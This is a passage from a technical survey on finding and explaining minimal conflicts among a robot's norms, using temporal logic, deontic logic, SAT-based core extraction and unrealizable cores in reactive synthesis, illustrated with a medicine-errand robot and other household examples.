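3. In this situation, doing what step 2 requires means not bringing the medicine home.
4. Whatever an obligatory act necessarily involves is itself obligatory, so the robot ought not to bring the medicine home.
5. By step 1 and the axiom, it is not the case that the robot ought not to bring the medicine home.

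Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, which leads to normative explosion, so it also follows that the robot ought to switch its camera on. A solver whose formulas leave out "ought" finds only that no run satisfies D, N1, N2 and N3 together.

Another argument against dilemmas relies on two other principles. One is agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do them all. The other is that "ought" implies "can". If the robot ought to obey each of the five norms, these principles entail that it can obey all five together, which is false. Defenders of dilemmas have usually rejected one of the two principles, and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration in 1973. The solver's test depends on neither, because it checks whether the robot can obey all the norms without assuming that it ought to.

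### Reasoning from maximal satisfiable subsets

Some agglomeration, or combining of separate obligations, seems necessary. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) discusses van Fraassen's example of someone who ought to honour their father or their mother, and ought not to honour their mother. It should follow that they ought to honour their father, but we can derive this only by combining the two obligations. If combination is unrestricted, however, clashing norms make anything obligatory. From "ought p" we can derive "ought p or q", and combining that with "ought not p" gives "ought q", where q could be anything. Van der Torre and Tan restrict the order of the steps, so that using one rule of inference early in a derivation can block the use of another later.

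Van Fraassen's own proposal compares outcomes by the norms they fulfil. Roughly, p ought to be the case if some outcome with p fulfils a set of norms that no outcome without p fulfils in full. For a finite list of norms, this condition holds exactly when p follows from at least one maximal satisfiable subset. Of the errand's three such subsets, one leaves out N1, one leaves out N2, and one leaves out both N3 and N4.

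On van Fraassen's definition, the robot ought to bring the medicine home and also ought not to, but nothing absurd follows about its camera. A more cautious reasoner would accept only what follows from all three subsets. These approaches correspond roughly to "credulous" and "skeptical" reasoning. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* describes both and notes that the credulous one allows moral conflicts.

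Under the cautious approach, the robot must still keep the camera off, because N5 is in all three subsets. It must also obey at least one of the three subsets in full, which rules out queueing at the desk and then arriving home late with nothing. This second requirement amounts to Brink's disjunctive duty, written as a formula.

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre used maximal subsets to handle norms that apply after a violation. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory if a holds. The facts are the input and the resulting obligations are the output. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) keeps only the maximal subsets of norms whose output does not conflict with the input. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) illustrates this with three norms: help your neighbour; if you help, tell them that you are coming; if you don't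 help, don't tell them. Suppose it is settled that you will not help. Without the constraint, the first norm makes helping obligatory, the second then makes telling obligatory, and the third forbids it. With the constraint, the first norm is removed because its output conflicts with the facts. The second then no longer applies, and the third still forbids telling your neighbour.

The same thing happens if the robot is already outside with unpaid medicine. D now includes a state that violates N2, so {N2} is a minimal conflict. Another norm, such as "bring unpaid goods straight back", can still take effect, because no future action can repair the breach of N2.

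### When another rule removes a clash

The theory of minimal conflicts assumes that adding a norm never resolves a conflict. This assumption often fails for ordinary instructions, because people add exceptions later. Olson and colleagues give the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she withdraws part of that instruction by allowing the agent to tell her husband what prescriptions she takes.

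Consider a home-care robot with three rules about curtains:

- R1: when the resident asks for open curtains, open them, unless an exception is in force.
- R2: while the resident is undressed, keep the curtains closed.
- R3: being undressed is an exception to R1.

The resident is undressed and asks the robot to open the curtains. Under R1 and R2 alone, no exception applies, so the robot must both open the curtains and keep them closed. Adding R3 cancels the duty to open them, so the robot can comply by leaving them closed. By the ordinary definition, {R1, R2} is therefore a minimal conflict, even though the larger set {R1, R2, R3} is consistent.

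Gerhard Brewka, Matthias Thimm and Markus Ulbricht solved this problem in *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) and a longer article, *Strong inconsistency* (2019). Let K be the full set of rules. A subset of K is strongly inconsistent if it is inconsistent and remains so no matter which other rules from K are added. {R1, R2} is not strongly inconsistent, because adding R3 makes it consistent. The three curtain rules have no strongly inconsistent subset, which is correct because the robot can obey them.

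A fourth rule shows why the new definition matters for repairs. Suppose R4 requires open curtains when the smoke alarm sounds, and the alarm sounds while the resident is undressed and asking for open curtains. R4 then conflicts with R2, and no exception covers this conflict.

| Definition | Minimal conflicts | Repairs calculated from them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inconsistency | {R1, R2}, {R2, R4} | {R2}, {R1, R4} |
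| Strong inconsistency | {R2, R4} | {R2}, {R4} |

Somebody who wants to keep R2 only has to drop R4, because R3 already resolves the conflict involving R1. The ordinary definition wrongly implies that they must drop R1 as well. Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht prove that strong inconsistency restores the hitting-set duality in any logic. Removing a minimal hitting set of the minimal strongly inconsistent subsets leaves a maximal consistent subset of the rules, and every maximal consistent subset arises in this way.

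The theorem does not restore monotonicity. Under the earlier assumptions, removing more norms than necessary was wasteful but harmless. Here, removing R3 as well as R4 brings back the clash between R1 and R2. Testing for strong inconsistency also takes more work, because a solver has to consider larger sets of rules as well as smaller ones.

R3 belongs to no minimal strongly inconsistent subset, just as N5 belongs to no minimal conflict in the errand. But N5 is irrelevant, whereas removing R3 can create a conflict. Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht call formulas like R3 "consistency restoring". An owner who sees only {R2, R4} may wonder why the resident's request is not part of the problem, because the explanation omits R3, which is the reason.

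Writing the exception into the rule avoids these complications. "Open the curtains on request unless the resident is undressed" is a single formula that a temporal logic solver can treat like any other. Practical rule languages with "unless" clauses allow this, but whoever writes the rule has to know the exceptions beforehand, and nobody can then withdraw an exception separately from the rule.

Exceptions can apply to factual rules as well as to norms. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), adults are employed unless they are university students, and employed people ought to fill in a tax form. If Mary is an adult university student, she has no duty to fill in the form, although the norm about tax forms contains no exception.

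### How priorities choose

A ranking of norms can select among repairs, but the result depends on whether lower norms can together outweigh a higher one. Suppose the owner ranks N2 (no unpaid goods) above N1 (bring the medicine), and N1 above N3 (no charge without consent) and N4 (home by six). If a higher norm always prevails over any number of lower ones, the robot charges the card and violates N3 and N4. If the robot instead minimizes the total weight of the norms it violates, and the weights are 10 for N2, 3 for N1, and 2 each for N3 and N4, it goes home without the medicine. These weights respect the same ranking, but N3 and N4 together weigh 4, while N1 weighs 3.

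*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses weights to give specific norms priority over general ones. Weights also handle norms that apply after a violation. If the robot takes the medicine without paying and then fails to return it, the robot incurs two penalties, so returning the medicine remains worthwhile under any positive weights. When several norms interact, however, someone has to choose weights that express the intended priorities.

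Priorities can also resolve conflicts one at a time. In *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (2016), an argument is only as strong as the lowest-ranked norm it uses, and it cannot attack a stronger argument. The argument from N2 and N3 against bringing the medicine home is as weak as N3, so it cannot defeat N1. The argument from N2 and N4 fails in the same way. The robot therefore gives up N3 and N4.

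Giving up the lower-ranked norm in every conflict can sacrifice more norms than necessary, though. Suppose a robot should keep the baby asleep, vacuum the rug at noon, and leave the rug free at noon for somebody's exercises, in that order of importance. Vacuuming conflicts with each of the other two norms. Dropping the lower norm from each conflict would give up both the vacuuming and the exercises, but once the robot gives up vacuuming to keep the baby asleep, the rug is free for the exercises. An explanation of why the rug is free therefore has to mention the baby, even though the baby has no part in the conflict over the rug. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) allows for this by defining an explanation to include the norms behind the accepted argument, the norms behind an argument that defends it, and the relevant part of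 the priority ordering.

Ross doubted that any fixed ranking of moral rules could be right. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not if the harm is mild and the promise is important. The errand's ranking has the same weakness, because N1 should count for much more if the medicine is insulin than if it is cough drops.

A minimal conflict is the same whichever norm the robot gives up, so it doesn't show how the robot ranked the norms. An owner can object to the ranking only if the explanation includes it.

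More is lost if priorities remove the conflict before anyone looks for it. Olson and colleagues resolve clashes by timing and scope. A later permission creates an exception to a broader prohibition, and a later prohibition cancels any permission that falls within it. A narrower prohibition overrides a broader permission regardless of which came first, and where the two only partly overlap, the prohibition applies to the overlap. Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic conversations, which covered only one kind of action, sharing someone's preferences.

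SocialBot treats obligations as permissions, so it can always comply by doing nothing. If Karli says "you must share my health conditions with my children" and later "do not share my medical records", her later instruction cancels the earlier one and no conflict remains to explain. She may want this, but if she has forgotten her first instruction, she would probably want to know that the two clash. A minimal conflict computed before the priorities take effect would show her both instructions.

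## Computing minimal conflicts in temporal logic

Testing every group is feasible for the errand's five norms, but thirty norms form more than a billion groups, and each test requires searching through possible runs. Practical algorithms therefore use monotonicity to determine whether many groups conflict from a single test.

### Deletion

The simplest algorithm is deletion, the procedure that tries removing one norm at a time and puts it back only if the rest become satisfiable. On the medicine errand, in the order N1 to N5, it takes five tests:

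| Norm tried | Norms tested without it | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (bring the medicine home) | N2, N3, N4, N5 | Satisfiable: go home without the medicine | Keep N1 |
| N2 (no unpaid goods) | N1, N3, N4, N5 | Satisfiable: take the medicine without paying | Keep N2 |
| N3 (no charge without consent) | N1, N2, N4, N5 | Unsatisfiable | Drop N3 |
| N4 (home by six) | N1, N2, N5 | Satisfiable: charge the card and arrive late | Keep N4 |
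| N5 (camera off) | N1, N2, N4 | Unsatisfiable | Drop N5 |

The result is {N1, N2, N4}. In the reverse order, deletion drops N5, then drops N4 because N1, N2 and N3 already conflict. It keeps the other three, so the result is {N1, N2, N3}.

Deletion needs only one pass to produce a minimal conflict. The other four norms were satisfiable without N1, so any subset of them is too, and N1 remains necessary even if deletion later removes some of them.

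An owner who receives the first result learns about the deadline, while one who receives the second learns about the missing consent. Both explanations are correct. Deletion tries the norms in order and drops each one it can, so norms near the end of the list are more likely to appear in the explanation. If the program uses the order in which the norms were typed, the explanation the owner receives depends on that arbitrary order.

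### Halving the list

Deletion needs a thousand tests for a thousand norms, even if only three of them conflict. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain (2004) usually needs far fewer, and it deliberately uses the order of the norms, which are listed from most to least important. The algorithm splits the list in two, keeps the whole upper half in force, and finds which norms from the lower half are needed for a conflict. If the upper half is unsatisfiable by itself, a single test eliminates the lower half. The algorithm then keeps whatever it found in the lower half and searches the upper half in the same way.

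For the errand, with N1 as the most important norm and N5 as the least, it proceeds as follows:

1. The upper half is N1 and N2, which are satisfiable together, so the lower half must contribute something.
2. The algorithm splits the lower half into N3 and the pair N4 and N5. N1, N2 and N3 are unsatisfiable, so N4 and N5 drop out together and N3 stays.
3. It now searches the upper half while holding on to N3. N3 is satisfiable alone, with N1, and with N2, so both N1 and N2 are necessary.

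Five tests give the result {N1, N2, N3}. If punctuality matters more to the owner than consent, N4 comes before N3 in the list and the result is {N1, N2, N4}. Halving saves no tests on a list this short. For n norms and a conflict with k members, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests, which is fewer than sixty for three conflicting norms among a thousand.

QuickXplain leaves the least important norm out of the conflict if it can, then the next least important, and so on. Deletion gives the same result if it tries the least important norms first. If the conflict is {N1, N2, N3}, the owner would still have no compliant plan after giving up every norm ranked below N3.

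Niu, Xiao and colleagues use halving without preferences in *Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Core for LTL over Finite Traces*. Their program splits a group of norms in two and discards one half if the other half, together with the remaining norms outside the group, is unsatisfiable. If it can discard neither half, it splits both further. Given the errand's norms in the order N1 to N5, it returns {N1, N2, N3}, whereas deletion in the same order returns {N1, N2, N4}.

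Such disagreements are common. Niu and colleagues compared halving with deletion on 1,291 unsatisfiable formulas, adding the same shortcut to both. The two programs returned the same minimal conflict in 589 cases. In another 642, about half, their conflicts had no member in common, so a person would have received an entirely different explanation of the same failure depending on which program was used, though both are correct.

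### Finding every conflict

An owner who wants all the conflicts needs an enumeration algorithm. The best known is MARCO, from *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*. Kabir and Meel describe it as one of several algorithms that look for an unsatisfiable group, or seed, and shrink it to a minimal conflict. MARCO keeps a record of the groups it has settled, and always tests a group that is as large as possible among the rest. An errand run could go like this, with deletion as the shrinking step:

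| Group tested | Result | What MARCO learns |
|---|---|---|
| All five norms | Unsatisfiable | Minimal conflict {N1, N2, N4} |
| N1, N2, N3, N5 | Unsatisfiable | Minimal conflict {N1, N2, N3} |
| N2, N3, N4, N5 | Satisfiable | Minimal correction set {N1} |
| N1, N3, N4, N5 | Satisfiable | Minimal correction set {N2} |
| N1, N2, N5 | Satisfiable | Minimal correction set {N3, N4} |

After finding a conflict, MARCO rules out every group that contains it, and after finding a satisfiable group, it rules out every subset. A satisfiable group at this stage is always maximal, because MARCO has already ruled out all the larger ones as unsatisfiable, so the norms outside it form a minimal correction set. Five rows are enough to classify all 32 groups and produce both lists.

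MARCO prints each result as soon as it finds it, so a robot could begin its explanation before the search is over. Until the search ends, the owner can't be sure that resolving the conflicts shown so far will leave a compliant plan. An older program, CAMUS, computes all the minimal correction sets first and derives the conflicts from them. Kabir and Meel point out that the number of correction sets can grow exponentially, in which case CAMUS may never start deriving conflicts. Another program, ReMUS, looks for smaller seeds than MARCO does because they take less work to shrink.

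### Why each test is hard

These algorithms work for any monotonic logic and treat the satisfiability test as a black box, but in temporal logic that test is hard to compute. Deciding whether some finite run satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and the known methods can take exponential time. One source of difficulty is the length of the runs. A fairly short specification can require a twenty-digit binary counter to count from zero to its maximum, and any run that satisfies it has more than a million states. With a modest limit on run length, fixed in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete, like propositional satisfiability.

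Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulae* that finding one minimal conflict still requires only polynomial memory. LTLf is the usual name for LTL on finite runs.

Solvers test satisfiability in several ways. A bounded encoding translates runs up to some length into propositional logic for an ordinary SAT solver. A tableau splits each formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next state on, and abandons any branch that contains a contradiction. Resolution combines formulas to derive new ones until it reaches a contradiction or can derive nothing more. These methods test only satisfiability, so they cannot detect when satisfiable norms are unrealizable.

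Bounded encodings can create false conflicts because they limit the length of runs. Ielo and colleagues give the example of two norms, one requiring that β be true five steps from now and the other that it be false at that step. Together they form a minimal conflict. But if the solver considers only runs of up to three states, neither norm can be satisfied even by itself. The solver then reports each norm as a separate conflict, and a reader would conclude that each is impossible to obey.

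Their program, mus2muc, removes these errors by passing each candidate to a second solver with no length limit. If that solver finds a run that satisfies the candidate, the program raises the limit to the length of that run and starts again. The list is complete once every candidate in a full pass is unsatisfiable at any length. Any missing conflict would contain a smaller group that looked unsatisfiable only because of the limit, and that group would have appeared as a false candidate.

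### From the solver's formulas back to norms

A solver usually breaks the norms into many small clauses with extra variables, so a list of the clauses that produced the contradiction would be useless to the owner. Niu and colleagues report that translating a formula for temporal resolution can make it ten times as long.

Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Unsatisfiable Cores for LTLf Specifications*, solve this by giving each formula an activation variable, which acts as a switch. For the errand, with D again standing for the situation, the solver receives

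D ∧ (a1 → N1) ∧ (a2 → N2) ∧ (a3 → N3) ∧ (a4 → N4) ∧ (a5 → N5)

and the assumption that all five switches are on in the first state. If a switch is off, its bracket is true whatever the robot does, so the norm has no effect. The formulas in D have no switches and always apply. When no run exists, many SAT solvers can return the assumptions that they used to prove it. If the solver returns a1, a2, a3 and a4, then N1 to N4 form an unsatisfiable core. Roveri and colleagues prove the general result that a group of formulas is a core exactly when the whole formula is unsatisfiable with that group's switches on.

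The core in this example is not minimal, since it contains both N3 and N4. But it already excludes N5, so deletion can start from this smaller set.

One of the four methods in the same work goes further and computes a formula over the switches alone, whose solutions are all the unsatisfiable cores. It uses binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large logical formulas. For the errand, the result would be

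a1 ∧ a2 ∧ (a3 ∨ a4)

which is true for exactly six settings of the five switches, one for each of the errand's six unsatisfiable cores. The program picks one of them without checking that it is minimal.

### Parts of norms

Using one switch per formula makes it impossible to identify which parts of a formula cause a conflict. In one of the benchmark families that Roveri and colleagues used, each of the 20 specifications is a single formula, so the only possible core is the whole specification.

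A finer method represents each formula as a syntax tree, with the main operator at the root and the basic facts at the leaves, and finds the parts of the tree that produce the contradiction. Viktor Schuppan introduced cores of this kind for LTL in 2012, replacing each irrelevant part of a formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula easier to satisfy. *Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) instead replaces each irrelevant part with a new variable that may be true in some states and false in others.

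They illustrate the method with a hospital's rules for monitoring patients, where p means a nurse's check-in and q means a doctor's update to the record:

- φ1 = F p ∧ F q: each patient gets at least one check-in and at least one update.
- φ2 = G (p → X q): an update immediately follows every check-in.
- φ3 = G (q → X p): a check-in immediately follows every update.

No finite record satisfies all three rules, because the first check-in or update starts an alternation that can never stop. Among whole formulas, the only minimal conflict is {φ1, φ2, φ3}. A hospital manager who saw only this might delete the requirement for a check-in from φ1 and expect that to resolve the conflict.

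The syntax tree contains two minimal cores, one consisting of F p, φ2 and φ3, and the other of F q, φ2 and φ3. Either half of φ1 is enough to start the alternation, so a repair within φ1 has to remove both halves.

The cores also show where the other two rules can be repaired. Replacing any one of the four occurrences of p and q in φ2 and φ3 makes the specification satisfiable. For example, the manager could require that a check-in be followed by another entry of any kind, rather than by a doctor's update. The record could then consist of an update, a check-in and one more entry.

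Finer cores also make it matter less how the author divided the norms. A rule that protects two people could remain a single formula, and the tree would still separate the two protections. But a formula with parts removed is harder to put into a sentence than a list of complete rules. The method also searches only for runs up to a fixed length, so its cores are minimal for that limit, and a longer run might satisfy one of them.

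### What the benchmarks measure

Roveri and colleagues tested their four methods on 1,377 unsatisfiable specifications from 25 families, limiting each attempt to one hour and four gigabytes of memory. The specifications had 1 to 1,002 formulas, with an average of 98. Every formula was removable, so none of the problems included a fixed description of a situation like D.

The fastest method was an extension of aaltaf, a solver designed for finite runs. It took the least time on 1,261 problems and timed out on only 84. Temporal resolution timed out on 562 problems, but the cores it returned were usually the smallest found by any of the four methods. The method based on decision diagrams timed out on 990 problems, and the bounded encoding reached its limit of 50 steps without an answer on 1,278. No method solved 23 of the problems.

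Decision diagrams, one of the slower methods overall, were the fastest on most of a family of counter problems, which have few basic facts but chains of up to twenty "next" operators. The errand's deadline has the same structure, with a chain of up to six.

None of the four programs guarantees a minimal core, but many of the cores were small. Across the problems, the smallest core found had a median size of four formulas and a maximum of 74. Niu and colleagues later found that about half of aaltaf's cores were minimal.

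All five of their own methods guarantee minimality, and they confirmed that every result was unsatisfiable and became satisfiable when any member was removed. Their main test used 1,292 unsatisfiable formulas and a five-minute limit. Halving solved 80 more formulas than deletion and took about 20 seconds on average, half as long.

A shortcut made halving roughly 10% faster. It strips the temporal operators from the norms and tests whether a single state could satisfy what remains. If no state could, the formulas that contradict each other are a good first guess at the conflict. The program must still confirm the guess with the temporal solver, because "eventually a" and "eventually not a" contradict each other in a single state, but a longer run can satisfy both.

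When every norm has the form "always φ", it is enough to check whether a single state can satisfy them all, because the last state of any finite run that satisfies them also does so on its own. Finding a minimal conflict then becomes an ordinary propositional problem, which Niu and colleagues solved more than 300 times faster than with halving. This simplification does not apply to the errand, because bringing the medicine home is an "eventually" norm.

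Requiring minimality added little to the total running time. Halving with the shortcut was slower than the aaltaf extension on 74% of the formulas, but the total times were nearly equal. Almost 98% of the minimal conflicts had fewer than ten members. Ielo and colleagues report that mus2muc, which can list all the minimal conflicts, also outperformed both earlier systems at finding just one. The syntax-tree program of Fionda and colleagues also outperformed the available tools for its task.

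These experiments rated programs on how quickly they returned a core or how small it was, without having anyone read the results. Of the 1,377 specifications in the first study, 925 were random combinations of standard formulas, with no subject matter for a person to understand. A short core is probably easier to read than a long one, but even four formulas could be too hard for most readers if their operators are deeply nested. The benchmarks show that a robot could often compute a minimal conflict while its owner waits, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether the owner would understand it.

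### Why a particular run broke a rule

An owner may want to know why a particular run broke a norm, as well as why every run breaks some norm. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, explain a single run's violation using individual facts at individual moments. They look for a minimal set of these facts that guarantees the violation whatever the rest of the run is like, and for a minimal set that would have to change for the run to comply. The two kinds of set are related by the same hitting-set duality as conflicts and correction sets.

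Their example is a delivery robot that must eventually make a delivery after every request, and must charge in the next state whenever its battery is low. In one two-state run, the robot receives a request in each state, makes no delivery, and has a low battery in the second state. The low battery is by itself a complete reason for the violation, because there is no next state in which the robot could charge. Two other reasons follow from the definitions: the second request with no delivery in that state, and the first request with no delivery in either state. Changing just two facts about the second state would make the run compliant: the robot makes a delivery, and its battery is not low.

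If the shopping robot took the medicine without paying, an explanation of this kind would consist of three facts about one moment: the robot was outside, it had the medicine, and it had not paid. From these facts the owner can learn exactly when and how the robot violated N2, but not whether it had an alternative. The method can change "not paid" to "paid" at that moment even though the robot could not have paid without violating another norm.

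Fionda and colleagues ran their experiment on six logs of real processes, five from a 2020 business-process challenge and one of the treatment of patients with sepsis. A program learned a set of temporal rules from each log. Each distinct run in a log then gave one problem, which was to explain why the run satisfied or violated the rules, for a total of 3,422 problems. MARCO had ten seconds of processor time per problem and found every explanation for about 30% of them. It took 0.09 seconds on average to find the first sufficient reason and about one second to find the first minimal change, but in 155 cases it found no minimal change within the limit.

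Among the problems that the program finished, the median length of a sufficient reason was between four and six facts, depending on the log. The minimal changes were longer, with medians between 12 and 20 facts. In the log with the most reasons, the median finished problem had 177 separate sufficient reasons, and one had 1,087. Even though every reason is minimal, a person would still need some way to choose which ones to read.

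In an artificial example, a run breaks each of N rules once, all of the form "whenever a happens, b comes next". As with unrelated pairs of clashing norms, there are N sufficient reasons but 2ᴺ minimal changes. The earlier tool caupybara, which tries candidate changes one by one, took more than ten seconds when N was greater than four. The new program listed all the reasons and changes up to N = 12, where there are 12 reasons and 4,096 changes.

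## When the environment can force a violation

Suppose the owner in the medicine errand gives the robot a prepaid card for the shop's cash machine. If the machine works, the robot can draw cash in a few minutes, pay at the till and be home before six, with its camera off and no charge to the owner's own card. But the machine may be broken, and the robot can't find out until it tries to draw cash. At least one run now obeys all five norms, so a solver that tests satisfiability reports no conflict. Yet the robot can't guarantee compliance, because it doesn't control the machine. The norms are satisfiable but unrealizable, and explaining why they are unrealizable requires a different test.

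### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a temporal specification. Computer scientists treat it as a game between the agent and its environment. At each step the environment sets the facts it controls, such as whether the machine works. The agent observes them and then sets its own, such as where it goes. A strategy fixes the agent's next move after every possible history. The specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. The environment counts as an opponent, even if nobody in the shop is hostile, because a guarantee must cover the worst case.

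Few agents could guarantee much if the environment could do anything, so specifications usually have the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent meets these requirements". Many tools use a fragment of LTL called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), which allows three kinds of formula in both the assumptions and the requirements. GR(1) describes runs that never end, so the examples below adapt the errand by letting the robot stay at home once it arrives.

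| Kind of formula | Assumption about the environment | Requirement on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | The shop is open | The robot starts in the shop |
| Safety rule, which must hold at every step | A working machine pays out on request | Never be outside with unpaid goods |
| Recurring goal, which must hold infinitely often | The machine works | Be at home with the medicine |

Synthesis is much faster from GR(1) specifications than from unrestricted LTL. With unrestricted LTL, synthesis is doubly exponential in the size of the formula (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*). Raman and Kress-Gazit give the time for one GR(1) check as O((mnΣ)³), where m and n are the numbers of recurring goals for the environment and the robot, and Σ is the number of possible states. Each additional true-or-false fact doubles Σ and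 so multiplies this bound by eight.

Assumptions are also risky, because if one fails in practice, the controller no longer has to meet its requirements. Georgescu and colleagues warn that it may then behave arbitrarily. An owner could make the errand realizable by assuming that the cash machine always works. But if the machine were broken, the robot could take the medicine without paying and still satisfy the specification.

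### Unrealizable cores

An unrealizable core is a set of requirements that is unrealizable under the given assumptions but becomes realizable if any one requirement is removed. With the unreliable cash machine, the errand has two such cores, {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}. They match the minimal conflicts from the case where the robot had no way to get cash, because a broken machine leaves the robot in the same situation.

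A strategy that guarantees all the norms also guarantees any subset of them, so dropping a norm never makes the robot's task harder. Dropping an assumption can make the task harder but not easier, because the strategy must work against everything the environment could do before and possibly more. If the owner added the assumption that a broken machine always works again eventually, the robot could wait for cash and go home late, so {N1, N2, N3} would no longer be a core. {N1, N2, N4} would still be one, because the machine might not work again until after six.

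Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use the fact that adding requirements never makes an unrealizable specification realizable. The algorithms for finding minimal conflicts therefore still work if a realizability check replaces the satisfiability test. The duality with minimal correction sets also still holds, but these are now the minimal sets of requirements whose removal makes the specification realizable.

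Removing an assumption never makes an unrealizable specification realizable, so a program that deleted assumptions in the same way as norms would delete every assumption. In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) remove only requirements, because an explanation with fewer assumptions would confuse users by including environment behaviour that they had ruled out.

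*Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2008) introduced one-by-one removal for unrealizable specifications. It also defined an assumption as unhelpful if removing it does not change which groups of requirements are realizable. But Maoz and Shalom point out that removing several assumptions together can matter even if each is unhelpful on its own. Suppose the owner assumes both that the machine works and that a neighbour will bring cash by a quarter past five. The robot needs only one of these assumptions, so either can be removed, but not both.

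### Finding a core by repeated checks

Raman and Kress-Gazit apply the same idea to robots that must keep returning to certain places. An earlier analysis supplies a goal that the environment can block and a starting state from which it can do so. Their algorithm then applies the deletion procedure to the robot's safety rules. It puts a removed rule back only if the remaining rules, together with that goal and starting state, become realizable. This takes one realizability check per safety rule, so the running time is the number of safety rules times (mnΣ)³. The core it returns depends on the order of the rules and on the starting state.

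Their first example is a robot in a hallway with four instructions:

- H1: start at the left end, with the camera on.
- H2: do not be in region r5 while sensing a person.
- H3: always keep the camera on.
- H4: visit the goal at the right end.

The route to the goal passes through r5, so the environment can block the robot by making it sense a person at every step. The algorithm keeps H2 because the robot can walk to the goal without that rule. It drops H3 because the person still blocks the way when H3 is left out. The resulting core is {H1, H2, H4}, which includes H1 because the robot could otherwise choose to start beyond r5. The researchers' previous tool identified the goal correctly but highlighted every safety rule, including the irrelevant one about the camera.

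Könighofer and colleagues reduce the number of checks with delta debugging. This method splits the requirements into parts and tests each part and its complement, then tries smaller parts if none of these is unrealizable. It needed about half as many checks on average as removing requirements one by one, but it was slower on three of their large specifications. Maoz and Shalom minimize the recurring goals first, because checks with fewer of them usually run much faster. On student specifications for which delta debugging needed more than ten seconds, their program was typically over ten times faster.

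They also wrote a program, Punch, that finds every core, and they illustrate it with a lift that serves three floors. The lift starts on the first floor, must visit every floor infinitely often, and must not go up unless somebody has pressed a button. If nobody ever presses one, the lift must stay on the first floor and cannot visit the others. The specification has six cores, all of which contain the rule against going up without a request. An engineer who wants to fix the specification by dropping only one requirement must therefore drop that rule.

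In practice, unrealizable specifications often have several cores. Of 40 that undergraduates wrote for Lego robots, 28 had more than one core and five had at least 50. The cores were small, with roughly five requirements out of 25. Maoz and Shalom checked automatically that their cores were minimal, but Georgescu and colleagues later found that the Punch implementation could return non-minimal ones. Nobody tested whether engineers found the cores useful.

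### Deadlock and livelock

The hallway robot can move among the regions to the left of r5 forever without breaking a safety rule, but it can never reach its goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this livelock. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a state where every next move breaks a safety rule. Their example is a robot that starts in r5 and has two rules that apply when it senses a person. One forbids it from being in r5 and the other requires it to stay where it is, so when a person appears, it would have to both leave r5 and stay there.

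An observer can see exactly when a deadlocked robot breaks a rule, but a livelock has no such moment because the robot might still reach the goal later, however long it has waited.

To avoid repeated realizability checks, Raman and Kress-Gazit also developed a method that uses an ordinary SAT solver. It starts from a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to make the robot violate its specification whatever the robot does. For a deadlock, the solver receives the state where the robot is stuck, the environment's next move and the robot's safety rules. These cannot all be satisfied together, so the solver returns a minimal contradictory set of clauses, which the program traces back to the original instructions. In the r5 example, this identifies the starting position and the two rules about people, but not another rule about keeping the camera on.

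This result is the immediate reason for the deadlock. The solver takes the robot's state as given, so the result may leave out rules that forced the robot into that state.

For a livelock, the program writes out the safety rules for a fixed number of steps, fills in the environment's moves, and requires the robot to be at the goal at the end. If the number of steps is too small, the explanation is wrong. In the hallway, with eight steps or fewer, the core contains only the map, because the robot could not reach the goal that quickly even if nobody were there. The rule about people appears only at nine steps or more. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient and reliable way to find the smallest sufficient number of steps.

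The SAT method for livelock also requires a counterstrategy whose moves don't depend on the robot's moves. If they do, the formula must include every path through it. The solver then often returned these added constraints instead of the robot's own rules, so the researchers used repeated realizability checks for such cases.

The methods were tried on two household examples from the same researchers' earlier work. In the first, a robot must stay with any person it senses and radio for help, and may be in the porch only while carrying a hazardous item. The environment can cause a deadlock by presenting a person but no hazardous item while the robot is in the porch. The earlier tool highlighted every initial condition and safety rule. The SAT method highlighted a much smaller set of sentences, and removing any one of them made the task realizable.

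The second robot starts on the deck and must visit the porch. It has to avoid the kitchen when it senses a person and the living room when it senses a fire. The two never occur together, but the environment can keep the robot out of the porch by alternating between them. Repeated checks found only the rules that contribute to this livelock.

Each check in the second example took about five milliseconds. Most SAT calls took less than one millisecond, but in one variant of another example each call took about a minute. The researchers judged each explanation by how many irrelevant sentences it left out, without asking users. Their program highlights sentences in the user's own structured English, and related work gives the feedback in ordinary language.

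### Playing against a counterstrategy

Someone who learns that their specification is unrealizable probably had a way of meeting it in mind. Könighofer and colleagues let the user try it out. Their tool plays the environment by following a counterstrategy, while the user plays the system. The user always loses, but may discover why the imagined solution fails. The tool also draws a graph of all possible plays, which shows how the environment would respond to each move.

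Raman and Kress-Gazit combine such a game with cores. The user moves the robot around a map, and if a move would break a rule, the tool blocks it and displays the rule. For example, if the instructions are "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen", and the user tries to move the robot into the kitchen after the person, the tool displays "avoid the kitchen".

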